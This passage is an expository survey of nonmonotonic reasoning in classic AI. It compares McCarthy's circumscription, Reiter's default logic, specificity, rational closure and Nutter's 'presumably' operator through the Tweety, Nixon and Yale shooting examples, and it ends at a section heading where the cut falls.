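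The fact Tweety ≠ Chilly matters just as much. Without it, "Tweety" and "Chilly" name the same flightless bird in some models. That bird has to be abnormal, so some of these models are minimal, and the program can conclude only that Tweety flies if Tweety isn't Chilly. This conclusion is sensible at a clinic that may have filed the same bird twice, once under its name and once under its cage number.

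Reiter's default logic gives a different result. Brachman and Levesque apply it to the same two birds without the premise that Tweety and Chilly are different, and the program still derives that Tweety flies. Since Chilly doesn't fly, it follows that the two are different birds, although nobody has checked this.

McCarthy also wanted programs to presume that different names stand for different things. Reiter and David Etherington had pointed out that minimizing equality itself doesn't work. McCarthy instead treated the names as the objects and minimized a relation meaning "names the same thing as". This was awkward because the axioms could no longer use functions whose values are the things themselves.

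### Penguins, fixed or varying

Now add the fact that penguins are birds that don't fly:

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x) ∧ ¬Flies(x))

Every penguin is therefore abnormal. The database does not record whether Tweety is a penguin, and the program's conclusion depends on whether the set of penguins is allowed to vary.

Suppose it may not. Take a model in which Tweety is a penguin and therefore abnormal. To make Tweety normal we would have to stop Tweety from being a penguin, and the comparison forbids that. So a model with Tweety as a penguin can be minimal, and all we get is

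¬Penguin(Tweety) → Flies(Tweety)

If the set of penguins may vary, circumscription rules out the same model because it has more exceptions than one in which Tweety is an ordinary flying bird. The program concludes that Tweety isn't a penguin and flies.

| Predicates that may vary | What follows about Tweety |
|---|---|
| Ab | Tweety is abnormal if and only if Tweety doesn't fly |
| Ab, Flies | If Tweety isn't a penguin, Tweety flies |
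| Ab, Flies, Penguin | Tweety isn't a penguin, and Tweety flies |

The facts are the same in every row. In the bottom row, the program concludes that Tweety can fly because it assumes, without evidence, that Tweety is not a penguin. It makes this assumption because one more penguin would mean one more abnormal thing.

The denial also extends beyond Tweety. When the set of penguins is free to vary, the program concludes that there are no penguins anywhere, except possibly Chilly, who is already abnormal, so making Chilly a penguin adds no abnormality. (Brachman and Levesque have the program conclude that there are no penguins at all, which would be right for a database without Chilly.) McCarthy listed a similar conclusion, that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned one, among the method's unwanted results.

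The obvious correction is to add that penguins exist, but this can stop the program from concluding that Tweety flies. Suppose Tweety is the only bird the database names, and we add that there is at least one penguin. Every model now contains an abnormal bird, and in some minimal models that bird is Tweety, so the conclusion no longer follows. Reiter's rule would be unaffected, because the existence of a penguin somewhere is consistent with Tweety's flying. McCarthy suggested letting only the birds present in the current situation vary, but did not work this out.

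In *A Bird Can Fly*, when ostriches, penguins and dead things are held fixed, the program concludes that exactly these are prevented from flying, so Tweety can fly unless Tweety is an ostrich, a penguin or dead. Holding the exceptions fixed looks more careful, since a keeper can see from the conditional answer what to check. But the program has only rebuilt the long rule from separate lines, and the rule is just as hard to apply as before.

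An author can also mix the two. A clinic might hold the set of patients fixed and let the set of penguins vary. The program would then presume that Tweety is not a penguin and conclude that Tweety flies unless Tweety is a patient, which would have to be checked. The facts about birds don't determine which exceptions to hold fixed and which to let vary.

McCarthy held the set of birds fixed because, intuitively, people decide what is a bird before they decide what flies. He proposed recording such choices in a separate "policy" database listing what to minimize and what may vary, but called the idea "somewhat unsatisfactory". Lifschitz (1987), in *Circumscriptive Theories*, showed how to state the policy as axioms in the same knowledge base as the facts. Somebody still has to choose the policy, but others can then see the choice and reason about it.

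### Adding exceptions without rewriting old rules

McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, wanted databases to have what he called elaboration tolerance. A formalism is elaboration tolerant to the extent that one can change what it represents without starting over, ideally just by adding sentences. His test case was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. In English, one can add that one of the missionaries is Jesus, and anyone who knows the story about walking on water understands the new puzzle. In one of McCarthy's own formalizations, this change required what he called "education by brain surgery", which meant finding the sentence about the boat's capacity and rewriting it so that it didn't count Jesus.

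By this standard the bird rule does well. Reiter's logic required the author to revise the bird rule in order to stop the program from concluding that a patient flies. With circumscription the author adds one line and leaves the old one alone:

∀x (Patient(x) → Ab(x))

This has the same effect as Reiter's revised rule: the program leaves open whether a patient flies.

Some exceptions don't need to be listed. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, mentions birds whose feet are encased in concrete. Nobody would think of listing them, but a program with enough facts about flight and concrete could work out that such a bird can't fly. Minimization preserves everything that follows from the facts, so it would treat this bird as abnormal just as if someone had listed the exception.

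With only one abnormality predicate, however, the trouble over penguins and feathers returns, because a bird that is abnormal in one way is then abnormal in every way. McCarthy solved this by making things abnormal only in particular respects, which he called aspects. With a separate predicate for each respect, the rules for ostriches look like this:

1. ∀x (¬Ab₁(x) → ¬Flies(x))
2. ∀x (Bird(x) → Ab₁(x))
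3. ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab₂(x) → Flies(x))
4. ∀x (Ostrich(x) → Ab₂(x))
5. ∀x (Ostrich(x) ∧ ¬Ab₃(x) → ¬Flies(x))

Line 1 is the default that things in general don't fly. Line 2 exempts birds from it, and line 4 exempts ostriches from the rule that birds fly. McCarthy called such lines "cancellation of inheritance" axioms, which switch off a rule for a class of things without replacing it. Line 5 adds the presumption that ostriches don't fly, but allows exceptions, such as an ostrich in very low gravity and very dense air. The rule that birds have feathers has its own abnormality predicate, so it still applies to ostriches. With the sets of birds and ostriches fixed, the program concludes that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches.

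Without line 2, lines 1 and 3 would both apply to a bird. The bird would have to be abnormal in one respect or the other, and the program couldn't determine which.

Adding a new kind of flightless bird takes only two lines, but whoever writes line 4 has to know which rule would otherwise make ostriches fly and which predicate that rule uses. McCarthy doubted that people store their knowledge this way, since someone who says that birds fly is hardly thinking of a rule that things in general don't. Whoever adds the bird must also edit the policy if it lists the varying predicates by name and the new kind's predicate should be one of them.

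### Priorities

McCarthy had hoped that a program could simply minimize abnormality with every predicate free to vary, so that nobody would have to choose. A canary defeated this plan. Keep lines 1 to 3 and add that canaries are normally birds:

∀x (Canary(x) ∧ ¬Ab₄(x) → Bird(x))

Canary(Tweety)

In McCarthy's example, the exception is a canary in the 1930s gangster-movie sense, an informer. There are now two kinds of minimal model. In one, Tweety is a bird and flies, and line 2 makes Tweety abnormal in the first respect. In the other, Tweety is an informer who doesn't fly and is abnormal only in the fourth respect. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so the program can't decide whether Tweety flies. Because line 2 counts being a bird as an abnormality, denying that Tweety is a bird removes one abnormality. McCarthy found a problem of this form shortly before a deadline. Earlier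 in the same paper, he had written that even if everything could vary, it would follow that a canary named Tweety flies.

McCarthy's remedy was prioritized circumscription, which minimizes some abnormalities before others. If Ab₄ has priority over Ab₁, a model M beats a model N when

- the Ab₄ things in M are a proper subset of those in N, or
- the Ab₄ things are the same in both, and the Ab₁ things in M are a proper subset of those in N.

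The informer loses at the first comparison, so Tweety flies. McCarthy expected prioritized circumscription to prove the most natural and powerful variant, but he had no general method for determining the priorities.

Hanks and McDermott found a more damaging example, which Mott retells as a murder story. A murderer loads a gun, pauses and shoots the victim. By default, a state continues unless something ends it, so the program minimizes these endings. In one minimal model, the gun stays loaded and the victim's life ends at the shot. In the other, the gun stops being loaded during the pause, for no reason, and the victim survives. Each model has one ending that the other lacks, so the program can't conclude that the victim dies. Reiter's logic has the same problem, since it has an extension for each story.

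A priority helps here too. If the program minimizes earlier endings before later ones, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. McCarthy accepted this solution for problems that only require predicting the future from the present, and noted that it rules out using any information about the future. In both examples, the person who set the priority already knew the right answer.

### Compared with default logic

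A default theory can have several extensions, and someone then has to decide how to use them. Circumscription gives one set of conclusions, the statements that are true in all minimal models. Suppose we know that a and b are birds and that at least one of them doesn't fly. Reiter's logic has one extension in which a flies and another in which b does. Under circumscription, we can conclude that at least one of them flies, but this doesn't determine which.

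Circumscription also gives sensible answers in two cases that Reiter's logic gets wrong. If a broken arm counts as an abnormality and the program may vary which arms are broken, Matt has one broken arm and one usable arm in every minimal model. If Boris is either Swedish or Japanese, his hair is blond in some minimal models and black in others, so the program concludes that it is blond or black. But circumscription has the drawback that Poole's proof implies. If every kind of bird is exceptional in some way, the program may no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

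Circumscription also reaches general statements. McCarthy's example is a table with blocks on it. A default that a block isn't on block A unless someone has said so lets a program conclude, for each individual block, that it isn't on A. It doesn't let the program conclude that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription does, because the minimal models cover every individual, named or not. For a table whose contents someone has fully described, this is useful. The two-bird database without the penguin line, on the other hand, yields

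∀x (Bird(x) ∧ x ≠ Chilly → Flies(x))

which means that every bird in the world except Chilly flies. That is a lot to conclude from two records.

Default logic is better at expressing caution. McCarthy considered a rule that it is unsafe to cross the tracks if a train may be coming. In Reiter's notation this is

true : TrainComing / ¬SafeToCross

The program stays off the tracks as long as it can't rule out a train, but it doesn't conclude that there is one. This distinction matters to a traveler who wants to catch the train and would otherwise give up and go home. Circumscription has no direct way to make a conclusion depend on what is merely possible, and McCarthy conceded that its treatment of this example might not be completely satisfactory.

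Neither classical logic nor circumscription can account for unrecorded exceptions. If Tweety is a penguin but the program's facts don't include this, the real situation is one of the models of those facts. Classical logic keeps that model, so it gives no answer. Circumscription, with the set of penguins free to vary, excludes the real situation because it contains one more abnormal thing than the facts require. Holding the set of penguins fixed prevents this mistake, but only for kinds of exception that somebody has written down. If Tweety has clipped wings and nothing in the database concerns clipping, the program still concludes that if Tweety isn't a penguin, Tweety flies.

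McCarthy acknowledged in 1980 that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that circumscription amounts to a conjecture that it has. In a river-crossing puzzle the conjecture is safe, because a puzzle writer who wanted a bridge would have mentioned it. Someone at a real river should treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. McCarthy added that a program with a plan based on such a conjecture might carry it out at once, or might first look for facts that would change the plan. The minimal models are the same either way, so the program can't use them to decide which to do.

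## When two defaults conflict

So far, the statement that penguins don't fly has mostly been a hard fact. Few rules about the world are that firm. Suppose, then, that the line about penguins is only a default:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Penguin(x) : ¬Flies(x) / ¬Flies(x)

W = { Penguin(Tweety), ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)) }

Tweety meets the condition of both rules. If a program applies the bird rule first, it believes that Tweety flies, and the penguin rule fails its consistency test. If it starts with the penguin rule, the bird rule fails instead. The theory therefore has two extensions, or complete sets of beliefs that the facts and defaults support:

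E₁ = Cn(W ∪ {Flies(Tweety)})

E₂ = Cn(W ∪ {¬Flies(Tweety)})

Anyone who reads the two rules will choose E₂. Reiter's definition treats the two sets alike.

### Credulous and sceptical reasoning

A credulous program picks one extension and accepts every conclusion in it. Reiter thought of default reasoning this way, as selecting an extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. A sceptical program accepts only the conclusions that appear in every extension.

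Neither policy works for Tweety. The credulous program may choose E₁ and conclude that Tweety can fly, even though the database lists Tweety as a penguin. Its choice might depend on an arbitrary detail, such as which rule the programmer typed first. The sceptical program concludes only that Tweety either flies or doesn't, which is true of anything. A keeper who asks whether to release Tweety from the rooftop gets no answer, although the database has a rule about penguins.

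In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) considered the credulous policy unworkable because default logic provides no way to single out one extension. They accepted only sceptical conclusions. By that standard, a theory with one sensible extension and one silly one doesn't represent the problem adequately.

### Preferring the narrower rule

The usual solution is specificity, the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a rule about a wider one. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. Stating this principle precisely takes some work, because a program needs a test for "narrower" that doesn't depend on how someone happened to write the rules.

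Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed such a test. Poole treats defaults as hypotheses that can explain a conclusion, and separates facts that hold throughout the domain (penguins are birds) from facts about the case at hand (Tweety is a penguin). The test sets aside the facts of the case and considers which hypothesis would still work if we knew less. Let N be the general facts, and let hypotheses D₁ and D₂ explain the conclusions g₁ and g₂. Then D₁ is more general than D₂ if there is some possible fact p such that

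- N ∪ D₁ ∪ {p} ⊢ g₁
- N ∪ D₂ ∪ {p} ⊬ g₂
- N ∪ D₂ ∪ {p} ⊬ g₁

If D₁ is more general than D₂ and the reverse doesn't hold, we prefer D₂.

Poole's example is an emu named Edna, but the calculation for Tweety is the same. Let D₁ be "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and D₂ be "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety doesn't fly". Take p to be "Tweety is a bird". Given p, D₁ implies that Tweety flies and D₂ implies nothing about flying, so D₁ is more general. The reverse would require a fact that lets D₂ apply but not D₁. "Tweety is a penguin" fails because penguins are birds, so D₁ applies too. "Tweety doesn't fly" fails because it states the conclusion outright, which the third condition rules out. D₂ is therefore strictly more specific, and we conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

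Poole's test saves database writers a good deal of work because, unlike semi-normal defaults and circumscription, it lets them add "penguins don't fly" without revising or cancelling the bird rule, or even knowing that it exists. The test also works if the narrower class belongs to the wider one only by default. For example, university students are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but students typically aren't, so the program concludes that a student named Fred has no job.

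Combined conclusions are less reliable. Poole gives an example in symbols, which we can restate with Tweety and Fred. Suppose an alarm goes off if Tweety doesn't fly and Fred has no job, and a bell rings if Tweety flies and Fred has a job. Taken separately, the preferred conclusions are that Tweety doesn't fly and that Fred is unemployed, so the alarm should go off. But under the test, each of the two combined explanations is more general than the other, so neither is preferred. Poole calls this result "seemingly unintuitive".

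Specificity can also make sceptical reasoning more useful. *On Specificity in Default Logic* describes a method that keeps only the extensions in which the more specific default wins every conflict, and then accepts the conclusions those extensions share. For Tweety the penguin, only E₂ is left, so even a sceptical program concludes that Tweety doesn't fly.

### Ranking the rules

Specificity can also come out of a ranking that a program computes from the defaults themselves. Judea Pearl's System Z and the rational closure of Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor are two versions of the same construction. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, gives the procedure:

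1. Read every default as if it had no exceptions. A statement that is consistent with all of them has rank 0.
2. Set aside the defaults whose conditions have rank 0. A statement that is consistent with the rest, but did not get rank 0, has rank 1.
3. Set aside the defaults whose conditions have rank 1, and continue in the same way.

A statement with a higher rank is more exceptional. The program concludes b from a if "a and b" has a lower rank than "a and not b".

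Suppose the defaults are that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. "Tweety is a bird" is consistent with all three, so it has rank 0. "Tweety is a penguin" conflicts with them, because without exceptions Tweety would have to both fly and not fly. Setting aside the rule that birds fly removes the conflict, so "Tweety is a penguin" has rank 1.

| Statement about Tweety | Rank |
|---|---|
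| A bird that flies | 0 |
| A bird that doesn't fly | 1 |
| A penguin that doesn't fly | 1 |
| A penguin that flies | 2 |

A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird compares the top two rows and concludes that Tweety flies. If it is given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it compares the bottom two and concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. Nobody has to specify which rule has priority, whereas McCarthy's prioritized circumscription required a person to decide.

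If we add a fourth default, that birds have wings, the program sets it aside together with the rule about flying, because its condition, being a bird, also has rank 0. None of the remaining rules mentions wings, so penguins have rank 1 with or without them, and the program can't conclude that penguins have wings. Tan (2013), in *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability*, describes the same defect in a refinement of System Z: once penguins are exceptional with respect to flying, the system treats them as exceptional in every respect. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) points out that this problem doesn't affect robins, because nothing marks them as unusual birds.

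Researchers call this the drowning problem, and it also arises with red blood cells. In vertebrates, these cells typically have a nucleus, but those of mammals don't. According to *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018), an exceptional subclass like this one can't inherit any typical property of the wider class. A medical database that used rational closure therefore could not infer by default that human red blood cells have a membrane.

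A conflict between defaults about flying can make the ranking discard even a rule about yellow things. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* mentions yellow penguins, which aren't known to be unusual among yellow things. If yellow things are typically easy to see, the ranking still doesn't let us conclude that a yellow penguin is easy to see. The paper also considers a defense of the ranking, which is that penguins are known to be unusual birds, so perhaps a program should be cautious about giving them any normal trait of birds. That would be reasonable if exceptions tended to come in bunches, but caution about birds can't justify discarding a rule about yellow things.

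Lehmann traces the disagreement to two readings of a default. If "birds have wings" means that typical birds have wings, it implies nothing about penguins, and rational closure is right to draw no conclusion about their wings. If it means that we should presume a bird has wings unless there is evidence to the contrary, we should presume that penguins have them too. For the second reading Lehmann proposed the lexicographic closure, which counts how many defaults each possible situation breaks, starting with those of the highest rank. A penguin that has wings but doesn't fly breaks only the default that birds fly, while a wingless one also breaks the default that birds have wings, so the program concludes that penguins have wings. By the same method, it concludes that Matt, who has one broken arm, has one usable arm, whereas rational closure would conclude nothing about either arm.

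The drawback is that the conclusions depend on how the author words the rules. Suppose the lights are on by default and the heating is on by default. If the heating turns out to be off, the program still presumes that the lights are on. Now someone adds a third default, already implied by the first two, that the lights are on exactly when the heating is. With the heating off, "lights on" now breaks the new rule and "lights off" breaks an old one, so the two options are tied and the program no longer presumes anything about the lights. Lehmann thinks that any method based on the presumptive reading will have this problem.

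### Where neither rule is narrower

Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Hanks and McDermott use this stock example to show a theory with two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

Specificity can't determine whether Nixon is a pacifist, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. In Poole's test, knowing only that Nixon is a Quaker is enough for the explanation that he is a pacifist, and knowing only that he is a Republican is enough for the explanation that he isn't, so each explanation counts as more general than the other. The ranking also gives a tie. A sceptical program concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism, and Hanks and McDermott found it hard to imagine what else a logic could do with these premises.

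The two defaults tie because the premises leave out the information that would decide between them. Someone who wanted to know whether Nixon was a pacifist would look at his record. A credulous program instead accepts one of the two conclusions, without indicating that the opposite had equal support.

### The gun that unloads itself

Hanks and McDermott's story of the loaded gun, described above as a problem for circumscription, became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. It involves only one default, so there is no narrower rule to prefer.

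The default was supposed to solve the frame problem, which is the problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Eating breakfast doesn't put anyone to sleep, waiting doesn't unload guns, and nobody wants to write thousands of such lines. Hanks and McDermott follow McCarthy in assuming that facts persist unless something is abnormal. Write Holds(f, s) for "fact f holds in situation s" and do(e, s) for the situation that results from event e:

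1. Holds(Alive, S₀)
2. ∀s Holds(Loaded, do(Load, s))
3. ∀s (Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, do(Shoot, s)))
4. ∀f ∀e ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, do(e, s)))

Line 3 means that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them and is an exception to the persistence of being alive. The only default is that nothing is abnormal:

true : ¬Ab(f, e, s) / ¬Ab(f, e, s)

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. If a program applies the default from the earliest event forward, it reaches the expected conclusion. The victim stays alive during the loading and the wait, and the gun stays loaded during the wait. The gun is therefore loaded at the shot, and by line 3 the victim dies.

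But the program may also start with the shot and consistently assume that the victim survives it. By line 3, the gun then can't have been loaded when it was fired. By line 2, it was loaded before the wait, so by line 4 it must have become unloaded during the wait. This causes no contradiction, because the program hasn't yet assumed that waiting changes nothing, but it can no longer make that assumption.

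| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | What was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended extension | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ended a life |
| Other extension | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The wait unloaded the gun |

A credulous program that picks the bottom row would conclude that firing the gun is harmless. A sceptical program concludes only that the victim will be either alive or dead afterward. That conclusion is safe if the program refuses any action it can't show to be harmless, because then it won't fire. A program that refuses only actions it can show to be deadly may still fire.

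### How later theories kept the gun loaded

Some repairs, such as the priority for earlier endings, add a preference for one of the two stories. Yoav Shoham's logic makes its assumptions in order of time, and Lifschitz modified circumscription so that an author could specify the same order. Both methods gave the right answer, but Hanks and McDermott doubted that the preference was right in general. If several years pass between loading and shooting, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded.

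OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock, uses a different preference. According to *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, conclusions from causal knowledge take precedence over conclusions from persistence, the assumption that things stay as they are. The rule that shooting someone with a loaded gun causes death therefore overrides the presumption that the victim stays alive.

A more drastic repair does without defaults. For each kind of change, the author lists every action that can bring it about. Lenhart Schubert, in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, called such sentences explanation-closure axioms. If putting an object down is the only way for a robot to stop holding it, then a robot that does anything else is still holding it. Reiter turned this idea into successor state axioms, one for each changeable fact. For the gun and its victim they could be

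Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Unload)

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Waiting isn't unloading, so it follows by ordinary classical logic that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. The method also needs fewer axioms. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), the number of axioms grows with the number of changeable facts, whereas listing everything that each action leaves unchanged takes on the order of facts times actions. With 100 facts and 50 actions, that is about 100 axioms against 5,000.

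This works because of the assumption that the listed causes are the only ones, which *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* makes explicit. If a bystander can remove the bullets and nobody has listed that action, the program will prove that the gun is still loaded. In one way, an unrecorded exception is worse here than under default logic. If somebody reports that the gun is empty after the wait, default logic can withdraw its presumption that the gun is loaded, but this program ends up with a contradiction, like the database with "all birds fly".

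Reiter's 1980 logic turned out to have had a workable answer as well. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem. They tested McCarthy's abnormality axioms with a default added. Reiter's version says directly that a fact which holds before an action also holds afterward, if that is consistent. People lost confidence in it anyway, and it recovered only after researchers noticed in 1987 that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults. That led them to write the effects of actions as one-way rules too. For the gun, such a program might read

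loaded₂ ← loaded₁, not ¬loaded₂

alive₃ ← alive₂, not ¬alive₃

¬alive₃ ← loaded₂

where "not" means that the program can't derive what follows, and the numbers mark the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Given loaded₁ and alive₂, nothing here yields ¬loaded₂, so the gun stays loaded. The last line then yields the victim's death, which blocks the line above it. There is only one acceptable set of beliefs. The silly story needed to reason backward from a surviving victim to an unloaded gun, and a one-way rule doesn't allow this. An ordinary implication in the last line would, and it would bring the second story back.

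### What people do with the test problems

In each of these disputes, researchers relied on their own intuitions to decide which answer was right. In 1989 Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for nonmonotonic logics, with answers that researchers generally accepted and that future logics were supposed to reproduce. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) noticed that the field justified itself by how well ordinary people reason with defaults, yet nobody had checked how they do it.

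Eighty psychology students received versions of the four simplest problems. In each problem, a default covers two objects, one of which is an exception, and the question is about the other. For instance, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench. Where is the Black & Decker drill? The accepted answer is the cabinet, since an exception for one drill has no bearing on another.

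Elio and Pelletier varied three things. Some students learned where the exceptional object was, and others learned only that it was not in its usual place. Some answered for themselves, and others decided what a robot should conclude. Each student saw every problem twice with different stories, and one version included extra sentences describing what the two objects had in common. Students wrote their own answers and could answer "can't tell".

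Overall, 58.5% of answers matched the benchmark, 10% had the second object behave like the exception, 13.9% were something else and 17.6% were "can't tell". The details of the story mattered a lot:

| What students knew about the exception | Objects described as similar? | Benchmark answer | Like the exception | Other | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | Yes | 45% | 19.5% | 19% | 16.5% |
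| Where it was | No | 60.5% | 9% | 9% | 21.5% |
| Only that it was not in its usual place | Yes | 52.5% | 6% | 23% | 18.5% |
| Only that it was not in its usual place | No | 76% | 5% | 4.5% | 14% |

None of this should make any difference in the logics, but it isn't obvious that the students were wrong. One story concerned two confidential bids, which are normally in the department head's office. Both were unusually low and arrived two hours after the deadline. If one isn't in the office, that is some evidence that the other isn't either, because whatever happened to the first may well have happened to both. This evidence has no effect in a logic that assumes as few exceptions as possible, or tests each one separately, unless somebody writes a rule for it.

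The students also applied defaults less often when each object broke a different rule. The share of benchmark answers fell to 44% among students answering for themselves and 52.5% among those answering for a robot. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find an object odd in one way expect it to be odd in others. If so, systems with the drowning problem seem to reason a little more like people than their critics acknowledge.

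They also report an "Asimov effect", meaning that people want robots to be more cautious than people are. The results only partly support this. Students said "can't tell" more often for the robot on two of the four problems. On the other two, they said it less often and gave the default answer more often (76% against 62.5% on the simplest problem).

Pilot results on harder problems were stranger. The stories in one problem were about other things, so that nobody could rely on knowing about birds, but they had the same structure as this example: animals normally don't fly, birds normally do, and ostriches normally don't. About 90% of people concluded that birds other than ostriches fly. Adding that bats are animals that normally fly cut this to 53%, although bats have no bearing on whether birds fly. Under every theory, the right response to the Nixon problem is to draw no conclusion, but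 half the people drew one. They split evenly between hawk and pacifist, about as one would expect of credulous programs.

These were pilot data, but a later experiment also went against the theories. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* reports that a more specific rule tended to leave people undecided, whereas the theories predicted that it would override the general one.

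This weakens the usual argument for a logic, which is that it gives the answer "we" find intuitive. It doesn't prove the logics wrong, since people reason badly about plenty of things and a program needn't copy them. Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, complained that AI researchers appealed to human skill at default reasoning but used no data about it. Lehmann distrusted the familiar examples because, once the letters in a rule stand for penguins, nobody can tell whether an intuition comes from logic or from knowing about penguins. Lehmann therefore worked with letters that didn't stand for anything.

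Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, tried to avoid arguing from competing examples by judging a logic on general properties of its inferences. One such property is that learning something you already expected shouldn't make you give up any other conclusion. This is a better foundation than a set of examples, but it hasn't identified one best logic. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, still find that the main logics rest on different and often unstated assumptions about what an exception is, so it is hard for a database builder to choose among them. Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, had already doubted that a universal theory exists.

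The students in Elio and Pelletier's study seemed to treat each problem as something to solve, using whatever in the story looked relevant. What is relevant depends on what one is trying to do, so Elio and Pelletier suspected that a robust model of default reasoning would need to include the reasoner's goals.

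## The difference between a presumption and a known fact

When a program reaches a conclusion by default, it adds a plain sentence such as "Tweety flies" to its beliefs. The sentence looks the same whether the program proved it or only presumed it. Nutter (1983) argued in *What Else Is Wrong With Non-Monotonic Logics?* that this loses a distinction people know and care about.

Nutter's example is a living, unplucked bird named Roger:

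| What we know about Roger | What a nonmonotonic logic concludes | What a careful speaker would say |
|---|---|---|
| A bird | Roger flies | It is reasonable to suppose that Roger flies |
| A bird, and a healthy adult parrot | Roger flies | Roger flies |
| A bird, and a kiwi | Roger doesn't fly | There was reason to suppose that Roger flies, but Roger doesn't |

The logic gives the same answer for the parrot as for a bird we know nothing else about. It also treats "Roger flies" the same way as "Roger has feathers". We may be wrong that Roger is a living, unplucked bird, but if we're right, Roger has feathers, because all birds have a genetic disposition to grow them. But "Roger flies" could be false even if everything we know is true. When people ask "Are you sure?", they're asking about this difference. A programmer could recover it from the record of assumptions that Reiter wanted programs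 to keep, but no sentence of the logic expresses it.

The program loses more information when Roger turns out to be a kiwi. A nonmonotonic logic represents "there is reason to suppose that Roger flies" and "Roger flies" with the same sentence, so the program has to drop that sentence before adding that Roger doesn't fly. It then can't report that an expectation has failed.

Failed expectations are often the most informative thing about a case. Nutter describes two birds. Felix lives in North America, is under four feet tall, flies, and moves slowly on the ground. Oscar lives in Africa, is over four feet tall, can't fly, and runs fast. The descriptions cover the same four points, yet Felix could be almost any North American bird, while Oscar has to be an ostrich. A program that describes birds should therefore mention the traits that are unusual for a bird. To find those traits by logic, it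 needs to hold both "there is reason to suppose that Oscar flies" and "Oscar doesn't fly".

We couldn't tell presumptions from known facts by attaching a probability to each sentence. For example, we know for certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but we may only be guessing when we give some other event a 99% chance.

*Defaults Revisited* by Nutter points out that asking whether Roger can fly is harmless only because nothing depends on the answer. Suppose a treatment usually helps patients with certain symptoms but kills the exceptional ones. A medical program shouldn't recommend the treatment just because it has no information yet that a patient is exceptional. It shouldn't withhold an answer either, since the disease may also be fatal. Nutter wants the program to answer that the treatment presumably helps, and preferably to add what would make it dangerous. Nutter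 considers default reasoning without such warnings unsafe as well as unsound.

### Keeping the word "presumably"

Nutter, in *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic*, builds the warning into the language. The operator p means "presumably", or "there is reason to suppose that", and the bird rule becomes

∀x (Bird(x) → p Flies(x))

From Bird(Roger) we get p Flies(Roger), which means "presumably Roger flies". If we add that Roger is a kiwi and that kiwis don't fly, we also get ¬Flies(Roger). The presumption can be true of a bird that can't fly, so the program doesn't have to withdraw anything, and the logic is monotonic. On Nutter's account, default reasoning seemed to need a nonmonotonic logic only because researchers had left out the "presumably".

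Two rules govern the operator:

- If premises A₁, …, Aₙ yield C by an ordinary rule of inference, then the same premises with p in front of some or all of them yield pC.
- From ppA, infer pA.

Given that a dog will find Roger fascinating if Roger flies, "presumably Roger flies" yields "presumably the dog will find Roger fascinating". Nutter decided against keeping every "presumably" in a proof as a measure of how shaky its conclusion is. A long proof may use the same presumption five or six times without becoming less reliable, and several strong generalizations can support a conclusion better than one weak one.

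The new bird rule has no consistency test, so the program no longer has to show that ¬Flies(Roger) can't be derived. But it concludes "presumably flies" about every bird, including known kiwis. Anyone who wants to rely on this conclusion about Roger must first check whether the database also implies that he doesn't fly. This is the same search for exceptions that Reiter's rule required, moved to after the conclusion is drawn.

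The operator doesn't settle conflicts either. A program may derive both "presumably Nixon is a pacifist" and "presumably Nixon isn't a pacifist". Nutter admits that the logic is no help in that case, though another part of the program could treat the pair as a reason to investigate. With classical rules of inference, the program can also combine the two into "presumably Nixon is and isn't a pacifist", and then derive "presumably B" for any B. Nutter suggests avoiding the system's paradoxical results by using a relevance logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

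A program that concludes "presumably Roger flies" can pass the sentence on to a person, with the warning attached, and let the person decide. This works well for a travel program. If a customer wants to go from New York to Cincinnati via Athens, the program can presume Athens, Ohio, and say so in case the customer meant Athens, Georgia. A program that opens cage doors by itself has nobody to warn. It can derive that Roger will presumably survive being released from a rooftop, but it must still either open the door or keep it closed.

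### The jump from "tentatively flies" to "flies"

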